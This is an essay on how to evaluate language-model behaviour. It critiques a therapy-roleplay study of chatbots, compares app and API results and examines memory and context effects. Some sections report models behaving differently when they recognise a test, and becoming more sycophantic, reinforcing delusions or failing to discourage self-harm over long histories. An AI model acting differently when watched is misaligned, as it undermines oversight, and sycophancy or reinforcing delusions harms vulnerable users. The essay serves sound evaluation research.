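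Reasoning can also prevent a model from returning an answer, since it often counts towards the output limit. Sarkar tested 11 models on one prompt. Eight failed to return valid output with a limit of 1,500 tokens, but all 11 succeeded with 8,000. He doesn't attribute the failures to reasoning alone, because GLM-5.2 wrote over 4,000 characters of reasoning and still succeeded under the lower limit. Without a record of the limit and of why each reply ended, a reader could easily mistake these failures for an inability to do the task.

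### What current standards ask for

*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers report with what reviewers expect. It draws on 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences and survey responses from 89 people who had reviewed for those conferences.

| Practice | Papers that followed it | Reviewers who called it essential |
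|---|---|---|
| Name the model | 92% | 98% |
| Give its exact version | 16% | 82% |
| Print the exact prompts | 58% | 69% |
| Discuss prompts as a possible source of error | 22% | 61% |

The papers date from 2022 to mid-2025, so current practice may be better. Only about 15% of the reviewers contacted completed the survey, and those who cared most about prompts may have been more likely to respond. The resulting guideline has 11 items about models and prompts but none about saving replies, so a paper could follow every item and still leave readers unable to check how the replies were coded.

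Two standards for model graders cover more of the record. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for researchers who use a language model as a judge. The questions cover the model's version, the date of access, the settings, the structure of the prompt, how the final score is calculated and whether the researchers report unaveraged results. None of them covers which model the provider served on each call, and Yang discovered the switch from that detail.

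*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that creates much of the record automatically. For every run, it saves the exact command, the start and end times, the software versions and hashes of the grader's instructions. It also saves the values of settings the user left at their defaults, which matters because later versions may have different defaults.

In the sample record, a model won 3 comparisons, lost 23 and tied 2, and 2 results were missing. Readers can use these counts to check the reported win rate of 14.3%, which is correct if each tie counts as half a win and the missing results are excluded (4 out of 28). If the missing results counted as losses, the rate would be 13.3% (4 out of 30).

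Lushtaku and colleagues say these fields are enough to reconstruct any evaluation, but acknowledge elsewhere that hosted models can change. Their list has no entry for the served model either.

Government guidance is still early and mostly covers tests of ability. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's members include the UK and the US.

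In its guide, the network tells evaluators who refine their prompts or scoring to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The network explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as the caffeine test, from the guide, but this advice would also suit that test's pilot stage.

Records expose errors only if someone reads them. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting computer security tasks. They found refusals and tool faults, either of which could make a model seem less capable than it is. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, keeps detailed logs, and a newer tool called Transect helps evaluators check their interpretations against the transcript. For the caffeine test, the experimenter could read every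 refusal, every excluded trial and a random sample of the other replies before calculating any advice rates.

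## A study that combined resets, word bans and changes of setting

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini questions that therapists ask their clients. The researchers played the therapist, gave the model the role of client and assured it of their support. Grok and Gemini answered with life stories in which training was an injury. Gemini compared its early training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once", likened a later stage to strict parents and described its safety corrections as "Algorithmic Scar Tissue". Claude refused to play the client.

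These stories could have come from the role, since people expect a therapy client to have a difficult past. They could also have built up over the therapy, which lasted up to four weeks. Or the models may tend to describe themselves this way in any situation. In a longer version of the paper, from July 2026, Khadangi and colleagues added four experiments with 525 sessions to test these explanations.

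The researchers coded each answer for eleven themes, including training, limits, shame, fear of replacement, pressure from evaluation and worth that depends on being useful. They scored each session by adding up the number of themes in each of its answers.

### What each explanation predicts

| Source of the themes | New chat for every question | No therapy role | Different questions about the model |
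|---|---|---|---|
| The therapy role | Persist | Fade | Persist |
| The accumulating conversation | Fade | Still build up | Depends on the earlier answers |
| A stable tendency | Persist | Persist | Persist |
| The questions themselves | Persist | Persist | Fade |

Khadangi and colleagues compare the first three explanations. The fourth is a form of the wording explanation, and its predictions differ from those of a stable tendency only in the last column. The study did not test that difference because it used much the same questions throughout.

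### Resetting the conversation

The first experiment varied three factors with two levels each and tested all eight combinations (a 2×2×2 design). The setting was either therapy or an interview for a memoir or profile, and the interviewer was either warm or reserved. The model either answered everything in one chat or received each question in a new chat, with the same introduction every time. Each combination had 25 sessions, five from each of five products (two modes of ChatGPT, two of Grok, and Gemini Flash).

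Each session had eleven questions about the model and two unrelated tasks (a speed calculation and a summary of "Cinderella"). In the reset condition, what the paper calls one session was therefore 13 separate conversations.

Sessions with the full history contained slightly more themes than reset sessions. The difference was *g* = 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.41. Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread within the groups:

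*g* = (average with history − average with resets) / pooled standard deviation

The *g* statistic also includes a correction for small samples, which changes the result here by less than half a per cent. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.13 means that a randomly chosen session with history has about a 54% chance of containing more themes than a randomly chosen reset session. At the upper end of the interval, the chance would be 61%.

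An equivalence test ruled out a difference of 0.5 or more in either direction. It could not have ruled out 0.3, because the 90% interval extends to about 0.37. The average effect of history on the total could therefore be zero or modest, but is unlikely to be large.

That average covers five products, and history clearly increased the themes in only one, Grok Fast. The intervals for the other four included zero, and the estimates differed in sign. Each product had only 20 sessions with history and 20 with resets, so the experiment would have missed a true difference of 0.5 in any one product about two times in three.

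The two conditions are identical up to the first answer, because the model has read the same introduction and the same first question in both. Khadangi and colleagues also stress that these first answers contained equally many themes (*g* = 0.00). The match is a useful check on the procedure, like the duplicate account that Hannák and colleagues set up, but it can't measure an effect of history. The presence of the themes in the first answers does count against the accumulating conversation as their only cause.

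The last question asks the model to return to "the earlier conversation" and name the themes that repeat, but researchers also asked it in new chats, where there was no earlier conversation. Those answers still contained 75.2% as many themes as the answers with full history. The shortfall may have occurred because the question made no sense in a new chat, rather than because the model lost the history.

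### Why the trend across questions matters

With the full history, the number of themes per answer rose by an average of 0.044 from one question to the next. In the fresh chats, it fell by 0.037. A fresh chat contains no information about a question's place in the series, so the number must have fallen because the later questions happened to draw out slightly fewer themes.

The continuous chats used the same questions in the same order, so the questions should have pulled the trend down there too. The effect of history is therefore the difference between the two trends, 0.081 themes per question, or about 0.7 themes per answer between the first question and the tenth. Without the fresh chats, Khadangi and colleagues would have seen only the rise of 0.044 and underestimated the effect by almost half. The difference (*g* = 0.61) remained statistically significant after a Holm correction for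 the study's seven main comparisons.

So the conversation did contribute, even though the session totals barely differed. But the conversation was only ten questions long, and the experiment can't show whether the gap would keep growing across a hundred.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to stop the build-up halfway by giving the model an "authoritative" summary after the fifth question. It said that the client feels no shame or fear, doesn't see evaluation as punishment and doesn't expect to be replaced. The corrected sessions ended with no fewer themes than the uncorrected ones (*g* = 0.29, interval −0.27 to 0.85). Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge that the summary may have kept the themes going by naming them, and they propose a correction that avoids those words.

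### Banning words and changing the setting

The third experiment tested whether the themes depend on particular vocabulary or on the therapy setting. It had five conditions with 25 sessions each. Each session used the first seven questions from the reset experiment, giving 175 answers per condition. The table shows the therapy baseline and three of the changes.

| Condition | Answers with explicit training terms | Total themes compared with baseline (*g*) |
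|---|---|---|
| Therapy, no constraint | 17.1% | – |
| Therapy, training vocabulary banned | 1.1% | −1.05 |
| Third person, unemotional language | 60% | −0.07 |
| Performance review | 51.4% | +0.41 (interval −0.15 to 0.97) |

The ban cut the number of answers with explicit training terms from 30 to two. The number that described training in other words rose from 39 to 51, but the interval for that change included zero, so it's unclear whether paraphrases replaced the banned terms. Shame appeared in 74 answers without the ban and in 77 with it.

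Khadangi and colleagues take the surviving paraphrases as a sign that the underlying content persists when its usual words are unavailable. A simpler explanation is that the prompt called for paraphrase. It listed ten forbidden terms, such as "fine tuning" and "developers", and included an instruction to translate those ideas into everyday language, so a model that paraphrased its training was partly following instructions. Naming the terms may also have primed the model to write about training, as Rana's forbidden words sometimes did. Banning ten unrelated terms would help show how much of the change came from having any list of forbidden words.

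In the third-person condition, shame disappeared from all 175 answers and explicit training terms more than tripled, yet the total number of themes stayed almost the same. An answer in which the model is ashamed of its mistakes and an answer that mentions its training data each add one theme, so equal totals don't mean that the content was the same.

The prompt for this condition also changed several things at once. It replaced therapy with a "structured interview", required the third person, asked for unemotional language and banned psychiatric terms. Any of these changes could have removed the shame. The prompt also suggested "constraints" as a suitable subject, and 99% of the answers mentioned limits or constraints.

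The performance review is the best evidence that the therapy role is not the only cause of the themes, because they appeared with no therapist or client. For Grok they increased sharply (*g* = 1.60). But a performance review is also about evaluation, and Khadangi and colleagues told the model to discuss the failures it worried about and how it handled pressure. They also kept the same seven questions, including one about a recurring fear and one about a time the model had failed. They concede that the setting is related to the original one.

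### Anxiety scores and the interviewer's manner

The fourth experiment produced the largest effect in the study. After 13 open questions and the two unrelated tasks, the researchers gave each model the GAD-7, a questionnaire that screens people for anxiety. It has seven items, each scored from 0 to 3, so the maximum total is 21.

| Interviewer's manner | Average GAD-7 score |
|---|---|
| Warm therapist | 13.1 |
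| Therapist who asked for a more balanced version of each answer | 14.0 |
| Neutral interviewer | 0.04 |
| Therapist who invited the model to deny having feelings | 0.00 |

With a warm therapist, 80% of sessions scored in the range that indicates moderate or severe anxiety in people, while the 25 sessions with a neutral interviewer scored one point in total. The average in the last row excludes one session in which the model declined to answer.

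Scores moved from 13 to zero with the interviewer's manner, which a stable level of reported anxiety cannot explain. Recognition of the test cannot explain the gap either, because when asked afterwards, the models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, including those with high scores.

It is less clear which part of the interview made the difference. The warm version called the model a client in psychotherapy, while the neutral version called it a respondent and discouraged extra narrative. When the questionnaire began, the context window also held 13 answers in the corresponding style, and long descriptions of fear in those answers may well lead a model to produce anxious questionnaire responses that match them. The researchers never gave the questionnaire in a fresh chat after the introduction alone, which would have separated the introduction's effect from that of the answers. *The Two-Process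 Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) offers an example to follow, since it presents every questionnaire item in its own context window.

Differences in answer length make the theme scores from the same experiment harder to interpret. Sessions with the warm therapist averaged 50.6 themes and neutral sessions 38.4, about a quarter fewer. But the neutral prompt specified six to ten sentences per answer and the warm prompt eight to twelve, so the neutral answers had less room for themes. The more balanced versions of the answers also contained fewer themes than the originals, but the prompt had limited them to three to five sentences.

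### Session controls, wordings and records

The resets were sound as far as a chat app allows. Every session began in a new conversation with memory and personalisation turned off, and the researchers balanced the conditions across products and blocks of sessions. But they used the ordinary consumer apps, so every session included the company's system prompt, which could have contained instructions on how the model should talk about itself.

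The study did not use independently written versions of its prompts. The reset experiment used four introductions but kept the questions identical, so the resets could not rule out an effect of the questions' wording.

The word ban, the third-person instruction and the performance review were separate alternatives to the baseline, and none built on another. A cumulative design could have started with the third person alone and added the request for unemotional language in the next condition.

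This study's records are better than those of most studies that Korn and colleagues reviewed. Khadangi and colleagues print their prompts and describe a public release of scripts, transcripts and 7,600 coded records, with the passage that supports each theme. Checking totals against individual answers has already exposed mistakes. For instance, the session in which the model declined the GAD-7 had a stored score of zero, and three theme totals didn't match their parts.

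But the paper gives product names such as "Grok Expert" without model versions, and it doesn't give dates for the 525 sessions. It also contradicts itself in places. It reports the drop in themes after the more balanced restatements as 28% in one passage and 36.6% in another. It also says the unrelated tasks included recipes, but the printed prompts contain none.

The coders did not see the condition or the prompt, although an answer that keeps referring to "the model" reveals the third-person condition. The paper doesn't identify the coders or state whether they were people, and it leaves independent coding to later work.

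### A stable schema or leading questions

Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a "stable alignment conflict schema", a lasting pattern of self-description built around training, evaluation, constraint and worth. They judge this explanation consistent with nine of the ten tests they list. In their view, the accumulating conversation strengthens the pattern, and the interviewer's manner determines whether the models express it as confession or as technical description.

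These results may show only that the questions are good at drawing out these themes. The question "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?" mentions both evaluation and usefulness, and it drew the most themes of any question, about 4.5 per answer. Another asks what makes the model "cautious or self protective", and vigilance is one of the eleven themes. The caffeine experimenter would make a similar mistake if she measured how readily a model gives advice by asking it only about coffee at bedtime.

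The scoring also makes the themes hard to avoid. If a model answered that its developers had trained it on a lot of text and that it sometimes makes mistakes, it would probably score for both training and limits, even though the answer is true and expresses no conflict. When the researchers invited the model to deny having feelings, they also asked it to describe its constraints and design, so its answers were bound to contain those themes.

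Khadangi and colleagues reply in effect that a therapy client could tell any number of stories, yet the models kept telling the same few. That is a fair point about Gemini's talk of scar tissue, which nobody had suggested to it. It is weaker for the themes in general, because every therapy prompt told the model to answer as ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and a chatbot asked about its early days has little to talk about except training.

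It is also unclear how much of the pattern is specific to each model. The researchers compared the products' theme profiles using a measure on which 1 means identical proportions, and every pair scored between 0.947 and 0.971. They describe this as one structure with three accents, but models that answer the same leading questions would probably have similar profiles anyway. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour from an abstract description of a situation. Direct answers correlated at only 0.04 with what the models did, and the best indirect method reached 0.22. Even that signal seemed to concern AI assistants in general rather than the particular model.

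Better evidence for a model-level tendency comes from a different situation. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma and Gemini models produced expressions of distress when a user repeatedly rejected their answers, while no other model tested did so reliably. It traces the difference to post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the Qwen and OLMo families. Gemini may therefore have a real tendency towards this kind of language, which would also fit its extreme scores in the first version of the therapy study. But expressing distress after rejection is different from describing training as an injury, and the finding doesn't extend to ChatGPT or Grok.

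### The experiment that would decide

To choose between the two readings, a researcher has to vary the questions as well as the speaker's identity. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) did this with personality tests on 13 small open models. They crossed five personas with five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt, including the task instruction and the wording of the item. For a substantial share of the items, differences between equivalent versions explained more of the variation in the answers than the personas did.

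For the therapy study, the researcher would need two sets of questions. One would cover the original topics in new wording, written by several people who haven't seen the original questions. The other would ask about the speaker without mentioning evaluation, failure, fear or difficulty, for example "What do you do on an ordinary day?" She would have the model answer each question twice, once as itself and once as an invented trainee nurse. Khadangi and colleagues themselves recommend testing alternative identities.

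The researchers ask each question in a separate clean API session and record which model was served. The coders count only themes that a nurse could also express, such as shame, vigilance, pressure from evaluation and fear of replacement. They count training and technical limits separately.

| Questions and speaker | If the model has a stable schema | If the questions produce the themes |
|---|---|---|
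| Original topics, as itself | Many themes | Many themes |
| Original topics, as the nurse | Clearly fewer | About as many |
| Neutral questions, as itself | Still many | Few |
| Neutral questions, as the nurse | Few | Few |

The conclusion depends on the second and third rows. The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference between the model and the nurse would support a schema. Because her claim is about questions in general, she also needs a few dozen questions in each set.

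The result could fall between the two readings. On the original topics, the model might express far more shame as itself than as the nurse, yet express none when the questions are neutral. It would then have a tendency of its own that appears only when it is asked about those topics. Khadangi and colleagues define their schema as a "conditional organisation" of the model's output, which would cover this case, but the finding would be much weaker than evidence of a pattern that shapes how the model describes itself in general.

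## What clean sessions miss about models in everyday use

Most people don't use a model in a clean session. Their chats contain earlier messages, and the app may add memories, files or search results. A behaviour could therefore be much rarer in everyday use than in clean sessions, or common even if it never appears in them.

In Microsoft's *Models don't have preferences, they have context* (2026), an essay for software developers, Waldek Mastykarz criticises a popular kind of test. Someone asks a model in a series of empty chats which framework to use for a web app, counts the answers and announces that Claude prefers React. Mastykarz argues that if the chat included a project written in Svelte, a rival framework, the model would recommend Svelte. In his view, the empty chat reveals only a default learned from the training data, which he dismisses as "noise".

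The essay reports no trials, but the prediction is plausible. Someone who attaches a half-built Svelte app has already chosen a framework, so adding the files changes the question. The default could still matter to a developer starting a new project, who has no files to attach and may well be told to use React. How much it matters depends on how many people ask from an empty chat, which running more empty chats can't measure.

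### The same prompts in 800 users' accounts

A field evaluation tests a model through real users' accounts, with their own history and settings. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into new chats and copied the replies into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or companies the user might like. Two were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark about whether actions are morally acceptable. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same two models (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) through the API, with no history.

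For all nine prompts, recommendations varied more in users' accounts than through the API. When the prompt asked for companies, 93% of API replies recommended Tesla, compared with 35% of replies in users' accounts. For the clothing company Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also simulated users through the API by putting one of three things before the prompt: a stranger's randomly chosen conversation, a conversation chosen for its relevance, or a short description of an invented user. The invented descriptions tended to produce more varied recommendations than the other two methods or real accounts did. A simulated user can therefore exaggerate the effect of personalisation as well as understate it.

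On one of the MMLU questions, all four possible answers turned up in users' accounts. The researchers had chosen their four benchmark questions because the API replies to them already varied, so this doesn't show how much a whole benchmark score would change. To measure that, they separately tested 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with a simulated history or profile than in any of its clean runs. Its scores varied between simulated users by about as much as the 3.7 points separating the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

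On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave an answer in the runs with a simulated history that it had not given in any of the ten clean runs. That figure should be compared with a baseline, because ten more clean runs would also have produced some new answers. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has about a 24% chance of being absent from one set of ten runs and present in the next.

Field evaluations also give the experimenter less control. According to *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), an earlier version of the article with a methods appendix, 1,606 people started the survey and 800 finished. Of 32 usable links to participants' chats, four showed earlier messages, although the instructions required a new chat each time. ChatGPT users were also told to switch memory on and invited to fill in their custom instructions, so their accounts may have been more personalised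 than usual.

### The app and the API differ even without memory

The drop from 93% to 35% may not be due to memory alone, because the users' replies also came through apps with their own system prompts and settings, which may take the user's location into account. Separating these causes would have required testing the same apps with memory switched off.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared apps in that condition with the API. They turned off memory and other personalisation, opened a new chat for every question, and sent each prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API across seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and nine benchmarks. The gap varied widely, as these examples show.

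| Model and test | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, avoiding sycophancy | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, resolving ambiguous sentences | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, science questions | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, avoiding social bias | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The sycophancy test had the largest average gap, about 12 points, and was the closest of the nine to a test of behaviour like the caffeine one. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to close the gaps by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. This made the API replies about as inconsistent from run to run as the app's, but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the temperature made no significant difference on the two benchmarks where they tried it. They also couldn't confirm that the app and the API served the same version of each model, so the cause remains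 unknown.

Researchers also can't simply apply a correction to API results, because these don't always differ from app results in the same direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used temporary chats in the app to keep earlier conversations out. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app, but ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that models scored lower for hostility on psychological questionnaires through the API.

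Some of the Tesla gap may therefore come from the app itself rather than from any information it had about the user. How much is unknown, because none of these studies tested company recommendations with memory off.

### Adding a user's history through the API

An experimenter can study the effect of context without changing the app by adding the context to API requests. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The accounts came from posts, and an online community had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

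The models answered with no context, with a student's actual conversations as context, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context and the estimated percentage-point change with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
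| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Without context, Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five models. With a memory profile, its sycophancy rate was around 75%, and only GPT 4.1 Mini's was higher. A clean-session ranking would have misled anyone choosing a model for an app with memory. For GPT 5.1, though, the clean result still applied when the model had a memory profile.

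Jain and colleagues also tested a third kind of context, unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length as the students' own. These raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, about as much as the real conversations did. For those two models, much of the effect may come from having a long conversation in the context window, regardless of what it reveals about the user.

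The memory profiles had no such control. The researchers gave the model the profiles along with an instruction to personalise its reply, so the 45 points combine the effects of the facts and the instruction. Repeating the test with the same instruction and a profile of irrelevant facts would separate the two. The researchers also created the profiles with their own method, and commercial memory features may work differently.

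In a second experiment, the students rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. In 48% of pairs, they gave different ratings to the versions with and without their history. But the prompt asked for one policy the government could adopt, and two replies without any history might also have proposed different policies. The experiment included no such pair for comparison.

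### What hundreds of earlier messages can do

For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and selected 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long. They gave a new model each excerpt up to one of the user's messages and scored its reply. For the next message they went back to the original transcript, so the new model never read its own earlier replies.

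They then gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 messages from before each excerpt. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to the excerpts alone and in 41.1% when it also had the previous 350 messages, an increase that a one-message test could not have revealed.

The percentages don't come from exactly the same conversations, because only long ones had 350 earlier messages to add. Moore and colleagues avoided this problem in two of their other analyses by repeating them on a fixed set of excerpts, and the self-harm result needs the same check.

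A longer history also contains more of the original chatbot's harmful replies, which the new model might imitate, so the researchers used a regression to separate this effect from that of length. Among histories with the same share of earlier replies showing the behaviour being measured, delusional replies still rose by about 4 percentage points with each additional 100 messages, and attempts to discourage harm fell by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy. The regression doesn't account for changes in what the users wrote, so the apparent effect of length may come from conversations becoming more disturbed as they go on.

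Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 might have led the conversations in a different direction if it had written the earlier replies, so these results don't show how often its own users reach the same point in a conversation.

### When a prompt looks like a test

A short question with no history may also look like a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

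Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026). The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, as one would expect if models behave better when tested. But telling them that the situation was real also lowered it, to 12.2%. Perhaps either statement makes a request seem more serious.

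Nayan and colleagues also gave one small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of tasks framed as either real or hypothetical. Firm refusals fell from 16.5% on real tasks to 10.7% on hypothetical ones, but compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%). Ambiguous replies made up most of the difference. A hypothetical request is arguably a different request, so the fall in refusals needn't mean the model recognised a test.

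Some models that seem to recognise tests mainly recognise the format of tests. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.68 at telling test conversations from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When some real requests were laid out like benchmark questions and some tests were written casually, its score fell to 0.51. The models tested were all fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better.

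A more direct method is to edit a model's remarks about being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compares what a model writes after such a remark with what it writes when researchers cut the remark. In the most closely matched comparison, keeping a remark about a safety test raised the refusal rate by about 4 percentage points, while keeping one about a capabilities test made no significant difference. Recognising a test can therefore have a small effect on behaviour, and the effect depends on the kind of test the model identifies.

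A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal states of each of the six models they examined, and they warn that these states can differ from what a model says. Models that do mention testing may be unsure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes suspected that it was in a safety evaluation but was rarely certain.

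Realistic materials can remove obvious clues, such as exam-style layouts, answer templates and implausible details. Even real conversations can acquire such clues. Moore and colleagues replaced the names in their transcripts with invented full names, some with professional titles, which they acknowledge could look out of place in a casual chat. Realistic details also add content that may affect the answer for other reasons, so the experimenter has to test them like any other change.

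Many people might ask the plain caffeine question, but the top rung of the constraint ladder, with its threat to discard any answer that contains advice, looks much more like a test. To check whether this matters, the experimenter can add notes to the prompt, as in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026). One note in that study says that the company logs responses to improve its service, another that a safety team reviews the logs, and a third that the conversation is a formal safety evaluation. Comparing responses under these notes separates the effect of being observed from the effect of being tested. If none of the notes changes the advice rate, recognising a test probably has little influence, unless the model already treats the plain question as a test.

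### Causes and frequencies

Clean sessions are good for identifying causes, because the experimenter can change one thing at a time. Field evaluations are good for estimating how often a behaviour occurs, because they include the mixture of contexts that users actually have. The overall rate is an average of the rates in those contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

rate in use = sum over all contexts of (share of sessions × rate in that context)

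Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask the caffeine question in three kinds of context.

| Context | Share of sessions | Replies with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 60% | 30% |
| A stored note that the user sleeps badly | 30% | 55% |
| A standing instruction to be brief | 10% | 5% |

The rate in use is 0.6 × 30% + 0.3 × 55% + 0.1 × 5%, or 35%, which is close to the clean-session rate of 30%. The note and the instruction have large effects in opposite directions, so an experimenter who had only the 30% and 35% figures might conclude that context hardly matters. Clean sessions that add each of them separately would reveal those effects, but measuring how common each context is requires data from users. If the share of sessions with a sleep note doubled at the expense of those with nothing relevant, the overall rate would rise to about 43% without any change in the model.

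### Adding context back one factor at a time

An experimenter can combine the two approaches by starting with a clean session and adding history, a user profile and tools as separate factors. Each addition needs a neutral version, for the same reason Jain and colleagues needed synthetic conversations.

| Factor | Version that might matter | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| History | Ten exchanges in which the user mentions sleeping badly | The same exchanges without that remark |
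| User profile | An instruction to personalise, with a note that the user sleeps badly | The same instruction, with a note that the user owns a bicycle |
| Tools | A search tool that returns saved pages with health advice about caffeine | The same tool, returning pages that give only the amount |

The three factors, each present or absent, make eight combinations. Testing the neutral versions alone adds three conditions, for a total of 11. With 12 wordings per condition and 25 sessions per wording, she needs 3,300 sessions.

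Researchers need to test the history and the profile together as well as separately, because their effects may interact. In a hypothetical example, advice appears in 30% of clean sessions, 35% with the history, 45% with the profile and 70% with both. If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 50%. Testing each factor alone would miss the other 20 percentage points.

She can next repeat the clean condition in the app with memory off to see how much the app itself changes the result. Then she can recruit users to each ask ChatGPT the caffeine question twice, once in an ordinary new chat and once in an unpersonalised temporary chat, in random order. The temporary chat doesn't use memory or add to it, so neither chat should affect the other. The average within-person difference estimates the combined effect of memory, custom instructions and plugins in that group. The ordinary chats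 also show how often advice appears with users' own settings.

New chats leave out the effect of long conversations. To include it, a researcher could have some participants ask the question at the end of an existing conversation. Jain and colleagues suggest that testing prompts in users' own chats may give the most realistic estimates.

Even then, the participants are pasting in her question. Someone who asks about caffeine because they can't sleep may word the question differently and have more relevant history than someone completing a survey. To estimate how often such people get unwanted advice, she would need a sample of real conversations, shared with users' consent, in which they asked for facts.
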